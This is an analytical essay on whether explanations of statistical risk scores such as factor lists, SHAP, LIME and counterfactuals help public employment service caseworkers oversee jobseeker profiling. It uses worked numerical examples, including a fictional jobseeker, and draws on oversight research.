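# Whether Explanations Let Caseworkers Meaningfully Oversee Algorithmic Risk Scores

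## Jobseeker risk scores and the argument for explaining them

Public employment services (PES) are the government agencies that register unemployed people, help them look for work and refer some of them to training, subsidised jobs or other support. Many of these agencies decide who gets which support by profiling, which means sorting jobseekers by a predicted outcome, usually the risk of long-term unemployment. Long-term unemployment means being out of work for twelve months or more, the definition used in *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of European services.

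A profiling tool gives each jobseeker a numerical risk score and often converts it into a category such as low, medium or high risk. In most services, a caseworker, the employee who meets the jobseeker, then looks at the category and makes the formal decision. What the caseworker sees partly determines how useful this check is, and a common proposal is to show them the reasons for the score.

### Why services profile

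Caseworkers cannot see every jobseeker early. In Greece, each counsellor had 665 clients on average in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. Many clients would also leave the register without much help. In a sample of German records for 2010 to 2016, only 15.2% of 643,690 unemployment spells lasted longer than a year (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*). Some of the shorter spells ended because the person stopped reporting to the service, so they did not all end in a job.

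*Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) gives two main purposes for profiling. One is to cut deadweight, the economists' term for money spent on people who would have found work anyway, and the other is to move resources towards those who most need help. The United States came first, in 1993, when the Clinton administration required states to identify the claimants most likely to use up their unemployment benefit and send them to compulsory re-employment services. Australia had a working system by 1998. Statistical profiling spread in Europe mainly in the 2010s, after the financial crisis had squeezed budgets and increased the number of jobseekers.

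### From data to score

The data usually cover age and other personal characteristics, education, skills, health limits and care duties. Some tools add signs of motivation, such as how a person searches for work or what pay they expect, and some add the state of the local labour market. Services differ in how much they collect. The developers of the first Dutch tool began with 550 candidate items and kept 20, nearly all of them from an online questionnaire. The Flemish tool uses more than 400 characteristics, mostly from records the service already holds. Its prototype also used jobseekers' clicks on the service's website, but the developers dropped these because the data were incomplete.

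In a rule-based tool, people decide how much each factor counts. The Catalan employment service, for example, adds up points for factors such as work experience and skills, with the points based on staff's judgement of what matters (Junquera and Kern, 2025, *From rules to forests*).

Logistic regression, the most common statistical technique in this field, takes the weights from the past instead. Developers feed in the records of former jobseekers, whose outcomes the service already knows, and the procedure finds the set of weights that fits those outcomes best. For a new jobseeker the tool adds up the weights that apply and converts the sum, z, into a probability:

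risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Anyone who has the table of weights can retrace such a score by hand. Machine-learning models are more flexible, but their scores cannot be retraced this way. The random forest behind the Flemish tool consists of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits past jobseekers (over 50 or not, previously unemployed or not) until the groups separate those who stayed out of work from those who did not, and the forest combines the trees' predictions. Age may therefore matter a lot in one combination of circumstances and hardly at all in another, so the model has no single weight for age.

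The gain in accuracy from more complex models is often small. *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services* (Pieterson, 2025) reports that when the Estonian service compared methods, gradient boosting, a tree-based method, performed slightly better than a neural network, and neither did much better than logistic regression. Bach and colleagues also found similar overall performance across their models, but the models flagged noticeably different people as high risk, so the choice of model can matter to an individual jobseeker even when it barely changes average accuracy.

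The broadest count of these tools comes from an OECD questionnaire of spring 2023. In OECD countries, 78% of employment services reported using a profiling tool, including rule-based tools, and roughly one in six had one that uses AI. For a newer European survey, carried out between April and June 2025, Jalvingh and colleagues asked 32 services how far they had digitalised profiling. Four did it entirely or mostly digitally, 18 mixed digital and in-person steps, and ten worked entirely or mostly in person. These answers do not show how many services use statistical tools. Croatia, for example, is among the ten, although its counsellors have statistical support. The newer figures on AI also help little, because they do not separate profiling from other uses. In the survey, 19 of the 32 services used AI for some purpose. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news summary of the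 same survey, gives 63% for "profiling or matching", which combines profiling with finding vacancies for people. The 2023 figures therefore remain the better guide to how common profiling tools are.

### From score to category

A risk score of, say, 45% affects a jobseeker's support only once the agency has chosen a threshold, the score at which the category or recommendation changes, and decided what people on either side of it will get. Data alone cannot determine where that threshold should be. Junquera and Kern distinguish profiling, which estimates something the service does not yet know about the jobseeker, from the decision rule that then allocates support, which may rest on political or moral grounds.

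The OECD's *Proposal for a Digital Tool to Identify Vulnerable Clients Needing Intensive Support* describes the Greek system in detail. Greece sets its risk cutoffs on a scale of questionnaire points. Other services set theirs on predicted probabilities, and several predict an outcome other than twelve months of unemployment.

| Service | What the score measures | Thresholds | What the category changes | Source |
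|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Job readiness, in points from 0 to 100, under fixed rules | 85, 65 and 40 points | The most job-ready get an automated action plan instead of counselling sessions | OECD; OECD |
| Flanders | Chance of finding work within six months | 65%, 50% and 35% | Those below 35% have the highest priority for contact with a counsellor | OECD |
| Netherlands (2019) | Risk of long-term unemployment, on a scale to 100 where a low score means high risk | 50 | Those below 50 get an early interview; the rest start with digital services | Desiere and colleagues |
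| Austria (2018 design) | Chance of three months' unsubsidised work within seven months, and of six months' within 24 | Above 66% on the first; below 25% on the second | The large group in between becomes the focus of support | Desiere and colleagues |

The Austrian row shows that a high-risk label does not always bring more help. Both Austria and the United States moved support towards people in the middle of the risk range, partly because programmes may work better for them. Under such a policy, someone whose score overstates their risk can miss out on a place.

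Every threshold also produces mistakes in both directions. In Greece, about a fifth of the people in the most job-ready category were still unemployed after twelve months, while 43% of registrations in the category furthest from work ended within six months. The mistakes also fall unevenly across groups. The Flemish prototype was right in 66% of cases, compared with 58% for a rule-based alternative, but the OECD reports that the prototype also had a greater tendency to discriminate against jobseekers of foreign origin. Desiere and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the method. A statistical model gives each person the average prospects of people like them, so among people who would have found work quickly, migrants are more likely than non-migrants to be classed as high-risk.

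### One jobseeker's path

Elena is a fictional 54-year-old jobseeker. A logistics firm has just dismissed her from her job as a warehouse clerk. The service and the weights below are also invented, though the direction of the weights follows what the OECD found in Greek records.

She registers online. The service takes her work history from its registers, and she answers questions about her education and health. The tool starts from a baseline of −1.7, which on its own means a risk of about 15%. It adds 0.7 because she is over 50, 0.9 for an earlier spell of long-term unemployment and 0.4 for the dismissal. It subtracts 0.5 because the register shows that she was in work throughout the six months before she signed on. The sum is −0.2, which gives her a risk score of 45%.

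This agency has set its thresholds at 25% and 50%, so Elena is in the medium category and gets a group workshop and a review after four months. If the upper threshold were 40%, the same score would put her in the high category, where people get monthly counselling and priority for training places.

A caseworker opens Elena's file before their first meeting and sees "medium risk" and perhaps the 45%. If the system explains the score, the screen also shows a factor list, which gives the characteristics that most raised or lowered it. Elena's earlier unemployment, age and dismissal raised her estimated risk, while her recent steady work lowered it. Counsellors in the Netherlands and Estonia see lists like this. Developers can take the list directly from the weights of a regression, but for a random forest they need an extra method, such as SHAP or LIME.

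At the meeting, Elena mentions that the firm kept her on its books for those six months without giving her any shifts. The caseworker has seen that recent work lowered her score, and realises that it should not have. Without the deduction, the sum rises to 0.3 and the risk to 57%. He overrides the tool's category by recording a final decision that places her in the high-risk group. Elena also has a bad back. The service has no record of it, so it isn't on the factor list, and the caseworker has to judge for himself how much it matters.

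Employment services differ in how much freedom they give caseworkers to depart from the score. A 2019 comparison by Desiere and colleagues found that the score automatically determined the timing of contacts or the type of service in Ireland and the United States, while Austrian caseworkers could reassign people and Swedish and Danish caseworkers could ignore the tool. In Norway, a counsellor has to confirm the category that the computer suggests. Catalan caseworkers changed the suggested group in 20% of cases, according to a 2017 evaluation cited by Junquera and Kern. Some jobseekers never meet a counsellor to review their category. In Greece, about 48% of jobseekers get a suggested category, but only 35% get a final one that a counsellor has reviewed, possibly because there are too few counsellors.

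### The argument for explanations

Pieterson interviewed 11 European employment services and found that they saw profiling jobseekers as a natural first use of AI, because they considered the risks low when a human still makes the final decision. But a caseworker who cannot tell when to disagree with the score adds little protection.

The usual answer is to explain the scores. *A new dawn for public employment services*, an OECD working paper from 2024, lists explainable results among the priorities for services that adopt AI. Desiere and colleagues argue that services can and should identify which characteristics raise or lower a person's assessed prospects. The Flemish service abandoned a neural network that matched jobseekers to vacancies, partly because it was virtually impossible to work out how it made the matches. Legal duties of human oversight also favour explanations.

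The hope is that a caseworker who sees the reasons will exercise meaningful oversight, that is, involvement that can change decisions and makes them better, as opposed to a formal sign-off. Elena's case went that way. For it to go that way in general, four premises have to hold:

1. The explanation correctly describes how the score arose. If recent work had not in fact lowered Elena's score, her caseworker would have corrected for something that made no difference.
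2. The explanation helps the caseworker tell wrong scores from right ones. A list that makes every score look more convincing, or every score more doubtful, does not do this. It also has to work against automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.
3. The caseworker is able and willing to act on that. Spotting the missing shifts would have been useless if the rules had forbidden an override, or if the appointment had been too short for the subject to come up.
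4. The resulting overrides improve decisions. Training places are limited, so Elena's may come at the expense of someone else, and the change is an improvement only if the help does more good with her.

The argument needs all four steps to work. Even if each step usually works, the failures add up. If a tool puts 100 people in the wrong category and each step works for four out of five of the cases that reach it, only about 41 of the 100 end up with a better decision.

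If one of these premises fails, that would undercut the narrower claim that showing caseworkers the reasons makes their check a real one. Explanations could still help a jobseeker contest a decision or a developer find a fault in the model, and caseworkers could still add knowledge that never passes through the explanation, such as what they know about Elena's back. Each premise has to be tested separately, because support for one is little evidence for the next. A perfectly accurate factor list may leave caseworkers no better at spotting errors, and caseworkers who override often may be making things worse.

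## What counts as meaningful oversight, and how to measure it

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, though many people use the two words as synonyms. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it calls oversight meaningful when a person is actively involved, can monitor the system in substance and improves the quality of its decisions. It calls oversight effective when that involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness.

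Both definitions require an improvement, but the first puts more weight on the person's role and the second on what happens to the people affected. As used so far, "meaningful oversight" combines the two and means that the caseworker can change decisions and, on the whole, makes them better than the tool's would have been. Under this definition, an office whose caseworkers make decisions worse does not have meaningful oversight, however conscientious they are.

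The EDPS also lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken. Several are easy to make about a job centre. People may assume that a tool's output does not affect the caseworker's judgement, or that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. They may also assume that this person has the authority and the practical means to override the tool, knows when to do so, and will do better with the tool than either would alone.

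The list also includes the assumption that explanations improve oversight. The EDPS objects that they mostly clarify routine cases and can create false confidence in unusual ones, where a human check matters most. It still recommends explainable decisions later in the document, citing research in which people valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and they had a strong incentive to get it right. Its position is that explanations can help oversight but shouldn't be assumed to.

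### Four things that pass for oversight

When an employment service reports that a human makes the final decision, it may mean only that a caseworker signs the file, which is easy to arrange and prove. But if the caseworker accepts a category mainly because the system produced it, the European Data Protection Supervisor considers the process equivalent to an automated one.

A right to override goes further, and auditors can check for it in the rules and the software. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a test of whether a human operator can take control at any time. The right may still be of little use in practice. According to the EDPS, Polish advisers could formally change the category a profiling algorithm gave a jobseeker, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited doing so.

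Services can count overrides from their records. Finding out whether caseworkers override well is much harder, because someone has to establish which cases the tool put in the wrong category.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), a person overseeing a system effectively needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS treats these four conditions as necessary. Meeting them does not show that oversight succeeds, because a well-informed and well-meaning caseworker with full authority can still pick the wrong cases to override.

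### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 jobseekers into high and low risk and gets 170 of them wrong. Two offices use it, and each overrides the tool for 50 jobseekers. Caseworkers in Office A correct 40 errors but also change 10 categories that were right, which leaves 170 − 40 + 10 = 140 errors. Caseworkers in Office B correct 10 errors and change 40 categories that were right, which leaves 200 errors, 30 more than if they had overridden nothing.

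Office B does barely better than an office that chose its 50 overrides at random. On average, 17% of those random overrides would fall on errors, so the office would correct 8.5 errors and introduce 41.5 new ones, leaving 203.

| | Office A | Office B | 50 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all categories overridden | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Right categories spoiled | 10 | 40 | 41.5 |
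| Errors remaining | 140 | 200 | 203 |
| Override rate when the tool is wrong | 23.5% | 5.9% | 5% |
| Override rate when the tool is right | 1.2% | 4.8% | 5% |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out how accurate the final decisions can be for any given override rate. By its formulas, 50 overrides of this tool could leave anywhere from 120 to 220 errors. Because there are only 170 errors to correct, an office that changes more than 340 categories must introduce more errors than it corrects. Below that point, you can't tell from the override rate alone whether the overrides helped.

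This makes real override figures hard to interpret. Catalonia's 20% override rate could reflect careful checking or overrides that did a lot of damage. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS says this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. I agree, but Offices A and B also agree with their tool 95% of the time.

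The last two rows of the table give a better measure. They separate the tool's wrong categories from its right ones and show the override rate in each group:

override rate when the tool is wrong = errors corrected / all errors

override rate when the tool is right = right categories changed / all right categories

For Office A, these rates are 40/170 and 10/830, so its caseworkers are almost 20 times as likely to override a wrong category as a right one. In Office B, they are about 1.2 times as likely. The tool is right 830 times and wrong 170 times, so overrides reduce the number of errors only if the first rate is more than 830/170, or about 4.9, times the second. Office B's caseworkers can tell wrong categories from right ones slightly, but not well enough to reach that threshold. The threshold rises with the tool's accuracy. If the tool were right 95% of the time, the threshold would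 be 19, and Office A would only just exceed it.

Psychologists have studied this kind of task for decades under the name of signal detection theory. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. The two override rates correspond to its hit rate, H, and its false-alarm rate, F, and combine into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

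Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means that someone cannot tell wrong categories from right ones. Office A's d′ is about 1.5 and Office B's is about 0.1. A separate measure, the criterion, is how much evidence people want before they act. The two criteria are close, at about 1.5 and 1.6, so the offices are similarly reluctant to override and differ mainly in whether they choose the right cases.

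Averages for an office can hide large differences between individuals. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. But individual caseworkers are hard to grade from a small number of cases. A caseworker with 60 clients would see about ten wrong categories from the tool in the example. Even if she were as good as the average in Office A, she would have about a 7% chance of correcting none of them.

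### Finding out which categories were wrong

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing when the tool was wrong. Waiting to see who stays unemployed is an unreliable way to find out, because support changes the outcome for the people who receive it. Other methods avoid this problem.

One way to measure oversight is to check whether workers override scores that the system calculated incorrectly. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which studied workers who screened calls to a child-welfare service. Some of the risk scores the workers saw were miscalculated, and the researchers could compare them with corrected ones. The workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong, apparently because they used other information from the call or the administrative records. This is good evidence that people can catch miscalculated scores,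 but weaker evidence that they can catch errors of prediction, where the calculation is correct but the jobseeker does not resemble the people in the data.

Another method is to plant errors. Some X-ray screening systems insert images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tell operators afterwards whether they noticed them. The EDPS recommends this practice as a model. An employment service could do the same with invented files, but these would test only how caseworkers read the screen. They would not test what caseworkers learn by talking to jobseekers, and Elena's caseworker found out about her missing shifts only because Elena mentioned them.

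Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare checklists with tests of whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. A checklist can confirm that overseers had training and that a stop button exists, but an organisation could tick every item without its overseers catching any errors. The tests are much more informative, but they are expensive, need specialist staff and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, nevertheless argues that organisations should assess their human overseers continuously, since poor oversight can leave people worse off.

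### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, though often they aren't. If a high-risk classification brings a training place, someone wrongly classed as low risk may miss help they badly need, while someone wrongly classed as high risk takes a place they didn't need.

Suppose the service considers denying help to someone who needs it five times as harmful as giving someone a place they don't need. If all of Office A's overrides moved people from high to low risk, its 40 corrections each saved an unneeded place, a benefit of 40 units, but its 10 mistakes each took help away from someone who needed it, a harm of 50 units. Office A therefore did net harm. If all of Office B's overrides moved people from low to high risk, its 10 corrections were worth 50 units and its 40 mistakes did 40 units of harm, so Office B did net good, even though it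 had looked little better than a lottery. The verdicts switch when the service considers the first kind of mistake more than four times as harmful as the second.

Signal detection theory has a rule for the individual decision too. A caseworker should override when the evidence in front of her is sufficiently more likely to turn up with a wrong category than with a right one. In the version given by *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, how much more likely depends on the tool's accuracy and on the stakes:

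required ratio = (chance the tool is right / chance it is wrong) × (cost of changing a right category / cost of leaving a wrong one)

The harm of each mistake includes the lost benefit of a correct decision. If both mistakes are equally harmful, overriding the tool in the example requires a ratio of about 4.9. If leaving a wrong category in place is five times as harmful as the other mistake, the ratio falls to about 1, and a slight doubt justifies an override. An employment service therefore has to decide how harmful each mistake is before anyone can grade its caseworkers. As with the threshold, it cannot derive this from the data.

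### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who run experiments on AI advice usually discuss these questions in terms of appropriate reliance, which roughly means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and finds little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Many studies report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but neither figure shows whether they were right to do so. Ten of the 22 count cases of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

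Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that such counts miss something. When a person accepts correct advice, they may have recognised that it was correct, or they may just have thought the same already. To separate these possibilities, the researchers record a decision before the advice appears and another one after it. They then calculate two rates:

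- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of those where they were initially wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which people kept their right answer, out of those where they were initially right and the advice was wrong.

They tested this with about 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews. For some participants, LIME was used to highlight the words that had most influenced the advice. Relative AI reliance rose from about 30% without highlighting to 39% with it, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (72% without and 69% with). The explanations seem to have helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice, which a caseworker checking a risk score needs to do.

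A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows how a single overall figure can mislead. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

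*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides people's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. It measures both losses by the value of the decisions, so worse mistakes count for more.

Job centres may find the two-decision method awkward because caseworkers often see the score before they have formed a view. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that people who commit to an answer first may then cling to it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, so the results may not apply to experienced caseworkers.

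### Hard cases

A caseworker who always agrees with a nearly perfect tool may be relying on it sensibly. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should accept the AI's answer, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether it was a sensible strategy given what the person could expect, rather than by how each case turned out.

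By that standard, the caseworker relies on the tool appropriately, but appropriate reliance is not necessarily meaningful oversight. She is a safeguard only if she would catch the rare wrong category. Otherwise she adds nothing, and the service could save her the time. Her record might look the same for years in either case, so planting errors is probably the only practical way to tell. For now the problem is mostly hypothetical in employment services, where tools such as the Flemish prototype are far less accurate.

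A second caseworker overrides a risk score for a good reason that is missing from the outcome data. A jobseeker in the low-risk category tells him that she has started caring for a sick parent. He moves her to high risk, she gets intensive help, and she finds work in four months. In the data, he appears to have changed a correct category to a wrong one.

Here too it makes sense to judge the decision by what he knew at the time. A colleague who doesn't know the outcome could review the file and his reasons. He needs to record those reasons before the outcome is known, and the service needs to say in advance what counts as a good reason. Otherwise people can justify almost anything in hindsight, as Langer and colleagues warn about oversight arrangements generally.

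A caseworker can have good reasons for an override that are not predictions, for example that a category is unfair even if it is statistically accurate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that oversight is supposed to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that views of what the fair outcome would have been can shift. There may be no correct answer to judge such overrides against. Reviewers can still check whether the caseworker applied the service's stated criteria consistently, but the two override rates will not show whether these overrides were justified.

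The last caseworker checks every file carefully and finds most of the errors, but is not allowed to change anything. This is not meaningful oversight, because the jobseekers get the same decisions as they would have without her. Her checks would count as meaningful oversight if she could refer doubtful cases to a supervisor who had the authority to change the decisions and regularly did. An evaluation would then need to measure the final decisions the two of them produce together.

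## What a list of contributing factors tells a caseworker

Elena's factor list repeated the weights in her tool. For a random forest, SHAP or LIME produces the list, so whether it correctly describes how the score arose (premise 1) depends on how those methods work.

### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the jobseeker's characteristics, and the payoff is the difference between that person's score and the average score.

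Suppose a hypothetical tool uses only age and time out of work. The average score is 0.30 and one jobseeker scores 0.70, so there is a difference of 0.40 to divide between the two factors. You would expect a score of 0.40 if you knew only her age, and 0.45 if you knew only her time out of work.

What each characteristic adds depends on the order in which you learn them. If age comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.30 to 0.40, and time out of work then adds the remaining 0.30. If time out of work comes first, it adds 0.15 and age adds 0.25. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

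age = (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175

time out of work = (0.30 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.225

The two shares add up to 0.40, and time out of work goes to the top of the list. For any number of characteristics, n, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the general rule, which amounts to:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

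S is a group of characteristics you already know, v(S) is the score you would expect from them, and the last bracket is what characteristic i adds to that score. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i. The sum runs over every group without i.

Now suppose the developers add a variable that carries the same information as time out of work, such as months on benefits in a country where everyone claims from the first day. The three variables can be added in six orders. Age comes first in two of them and adds 0.10. In the other four it adds 0.25, so its share is (2 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.20. Each duplicate adds something only when it comes before the other, so its share is (2 × 0.15 + 0.30) / 6 = 0.10. Age is now at the top of the list with twice the share of either duplicate, although the jobseeker's score is still 0.70. Even added together, the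 duplicates' shares come to 0.20, not the original 0.225 for time out of work.

Employment records contain many variables that nearly duplicate each other. The Swiss data in Räz (2025), *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, include separate counts of the jobs a person has held, the jobs they have not held, and the jobs in which they have less than one, one to three, or more than three years' experience. A caseworker who sees age at the top of a list may conclude that the tool judges people mostly by age, when age ranks first because the database splits work history into many columns. Conversely, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) points out that variables which depend on a protected attribute can push that attribute down the list and make it look unimportant.

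Developers also have to decide what "knowing only her age" means. They can average over real jobseekers of that age, as in the example above. A variable that the model never uses can then get a share because it predicts one that the model does use. Or they can fill in the unknown values from jobseekers of any age. An unused variable then gets nothing, but the model has to score people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' work experience. The model was not trained on any such people, yet its scores for them affect the list. Kumar and colleagues describe how researchers exploited this weakness to build discriminatory models with innocent-looking explanations.

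Exact calculation doesn't remove these problems. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an exact Shapley value can rank a characteristic that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that matters. It doesn't show how often this happens. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found more reassuring results when it checked SHAP and LIME against how similarly accurate models responded to changed inputs. Both methods failed in about 14% of the applicable comparisons, which suggests that they usually identify the most important factors correctly.

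### Why LIME can produce a different list

LIME, which the Swedish employment service has used, fits a simple model around one case. For Elena, it would generate several thousand fictional people who are like her to varying degrees and get the complex model's score for each. It would then fit a straight-line model to those scores, counting people more heavily the more they resemble her. The weights of that model become the factor list.

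LIME draws the fictional people at random, so a second run can give different weights. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this by repeatedly explaining a random forest's predictions for 120 people in American census data. LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than those of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also samples at random. Patel did not give the two methods equal computing effort, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, avoids this problem because it needs no random sampling.

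SHAP and LIME can also disagree even when both work as intended, because they measure different things. Suppose risk jumps at age 50 and then stays level. SHAP may give Elena's age a large share, because a 54-year-old has a much higher risk than the average jobseeker. If LIME uses only people very close to her in age, it may give age little weight, because being 53 or 55 would make no difference. If it uses a wider range of ages, it will detect the jump.

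The order of the factors is sometimes more stable than their sizes. Patel replaced people's exact ages with one typical age per band, without changing the model. Depending on the bands, the share SHAP gave to age changed a lot in 45% to 94% of cases without any change in the predicted class. But the ranking of factors barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A caseworker who uses only the ranking is therefore fairly safe from this kind of change, though not from duplicates.

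The choice of model can matter more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained several types of model on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings in cases where the models made the same prediction. Across 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% of the rankings differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based models and regressions often disagreed with each other. Both rankings can be faithful to their models, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But if the same jobseeker's top factor is "age" under one model and "earlier unemployment" under another, the list can't be a simple account of why she is at risk.

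Premise 1 therefore holds for SHAP only in a limited sense. The shares add up to the difference between the score and the average, but which factor ranks first can depend on how developers arranged the data. The premise is weaker still for LIME, because its list describes an approximation of the model that may change on the next run.

### What a faithful list leaves out

Even if Elena's list is perfectly faithful, her caseworker can't tell from it whether the data are right. The list showed him that the entry for steady recent work mattered, but the entry was false and looked just as it would have if it were true. With a bigger model, the list might have left the entry out. In the experiment that Wan and colleagues analyse, counsellors saw six factors from a model with 95 inputs.

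The list also doesn't show how close a score is to the threshold. Elena's score of 45% is five points below the high-risk category, but the list would show the same factors in the same order if that category began at 46% or at 80%.

The list also doesn't show how uncertain the 45% is. As a rough illustration, if the estimate were based on 20 past jobseekers like her, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, and she could belong in any of the three categories. With 2,000 past jobseekers, the margin would be about two points, but her caseworker could see the same list.

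The sizes of the factors are also hard to interpret, because SHAP measures them against an average. In a simple additive model like Elena's, Thackshanaramana gives a factor's share as its weight multiplied by the person's distance from the average. Being over 50 adds 0.7 to the sum in Elena's tool. If 30% of jobseekers are over 50, SHAP assigns her age 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49, and it assigns a 35-year-old −0.21 for not being over 50. Both figures are correct, but they are measured from an average jobseeker who is "30% over 50". Wan and colleagues doubt that caseworkers can make sense of this reference point.

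They also warn against reading the listed factors as causes. If the list shows that belonging to the "56+" age group raised a score, it means only that age raised the model's estimate. A caseworker can easily read it as "she will struggle to find work because she is over 56", which may not be true. Age could be standing in for outdated qualifications or poor health. *Feature Importance* (2023) shows mathematically that a Shapley value can be large for a variable that has no functional relationship with the outcome.

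Even if a listed factor does cause unemployment, a caseworker can't tell from it what the service should do. Nobody can change Elena's age or her past unemployment, and a model that predicts unemployment doesn't estimate whether a training place would improve her chances.

### What caseworkers know and the records leave out

The list also can't include facts missing from the data, such as Elena's bad back. Two studies of Danish job centres show how much can be missing, and that some of it is left out on purpose.

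In *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed seven caseworkers at a large job centre near Copenhagen, spending four weeks there over seven months. Officially, the caseworkers placed people on cash benefits in one of two groups: those who could take a full-time job within three months, and those who first needed other help. Among themselves, they made much finer distinctions, speaking of "light" and "heavy" cases within each group. They based these partly on what they noticed in meetings, such as someone smelling of alcohol or becoming upset when the conversation turned to health.

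The caseworkers deliberately kept these judgements out of the files. Jobseekers have a right to read their records, and the caseworkers did not want them to see themselves described as "heavy". They also worried that outsiders would misread the labels, or that a label would stick after the person had changed.

The official categories could be misleading too. One man had not worked for eight years but was still classed as ready to work. His caseworker thought this had to be wrong, but moving him to another group required medical documents the job centre did not have. A tool that used this category might treat it as a sign of good prospects. A faithful factor list would then show "ready to work" as a reason for the lower score, and the caseworker would know to distrust it. An explanation could therefore expose a misleading record, as it did with Elena's missing shifts, but it could not draw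 attention to the smell of alcohol, which has no entry.

*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) draws on a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers, followed by interviews with job-centre staff and observations of their meetings. One participant explained that it matters why someone lost a job, since downsizing, a quarrel with the boss and illness call for different responses. Some jobseekers were ill but had no diagnosis yet. Caseworkers could request medical records, but sometimes held off because the jobseeker might take the request as a sign of distrust.

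In the same study, a caseworker registered a woman who used cannabis as on sick leave so that she could concentrate on starting treatment without having to apply for jobs. A factor list based on that record might show sick leave but would not show the addiction or the treatment plan behind it.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) argues that because employment services already have large datasets, better prediction usually requires richer information about each jobseeker. The Danish caseworkers had such information but thought it wrong to record. Some of their judgments may also have been mistaken. Their informal categories included "the lazy" and people who "try to cheat", and the researchers deliberately did not judge whether these descriptions were accurate. Caseworkers' beliefs about a jobseeker beyond the listed factors can therefore include prejudice as well as insight.

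### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have put them in a different category, usually the smallest such change. Elena's tool is simple enough that these changes can be worked out by hand. Removing the deduction for recent work, as her caseworker did, moves her into the high category. Without her earlier spell of long-term unemployment, her score would be just under 25% and her category low. Changing any other single entry would leave her in the medium category. If she were under 50, for example, her score would be about 29%.

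The counterfactual shows the caseworker which errors could change Elena's category, which the factor list doesn't. Age is the second-largest factor on her list, but an error in her recorded age would not change her category, whereas an error in her recent work history would. A caseworker with ten minutes should therefore check the work history. The counterfactual also gives some sense of how near the threshold is, because it shows how much would have to change.

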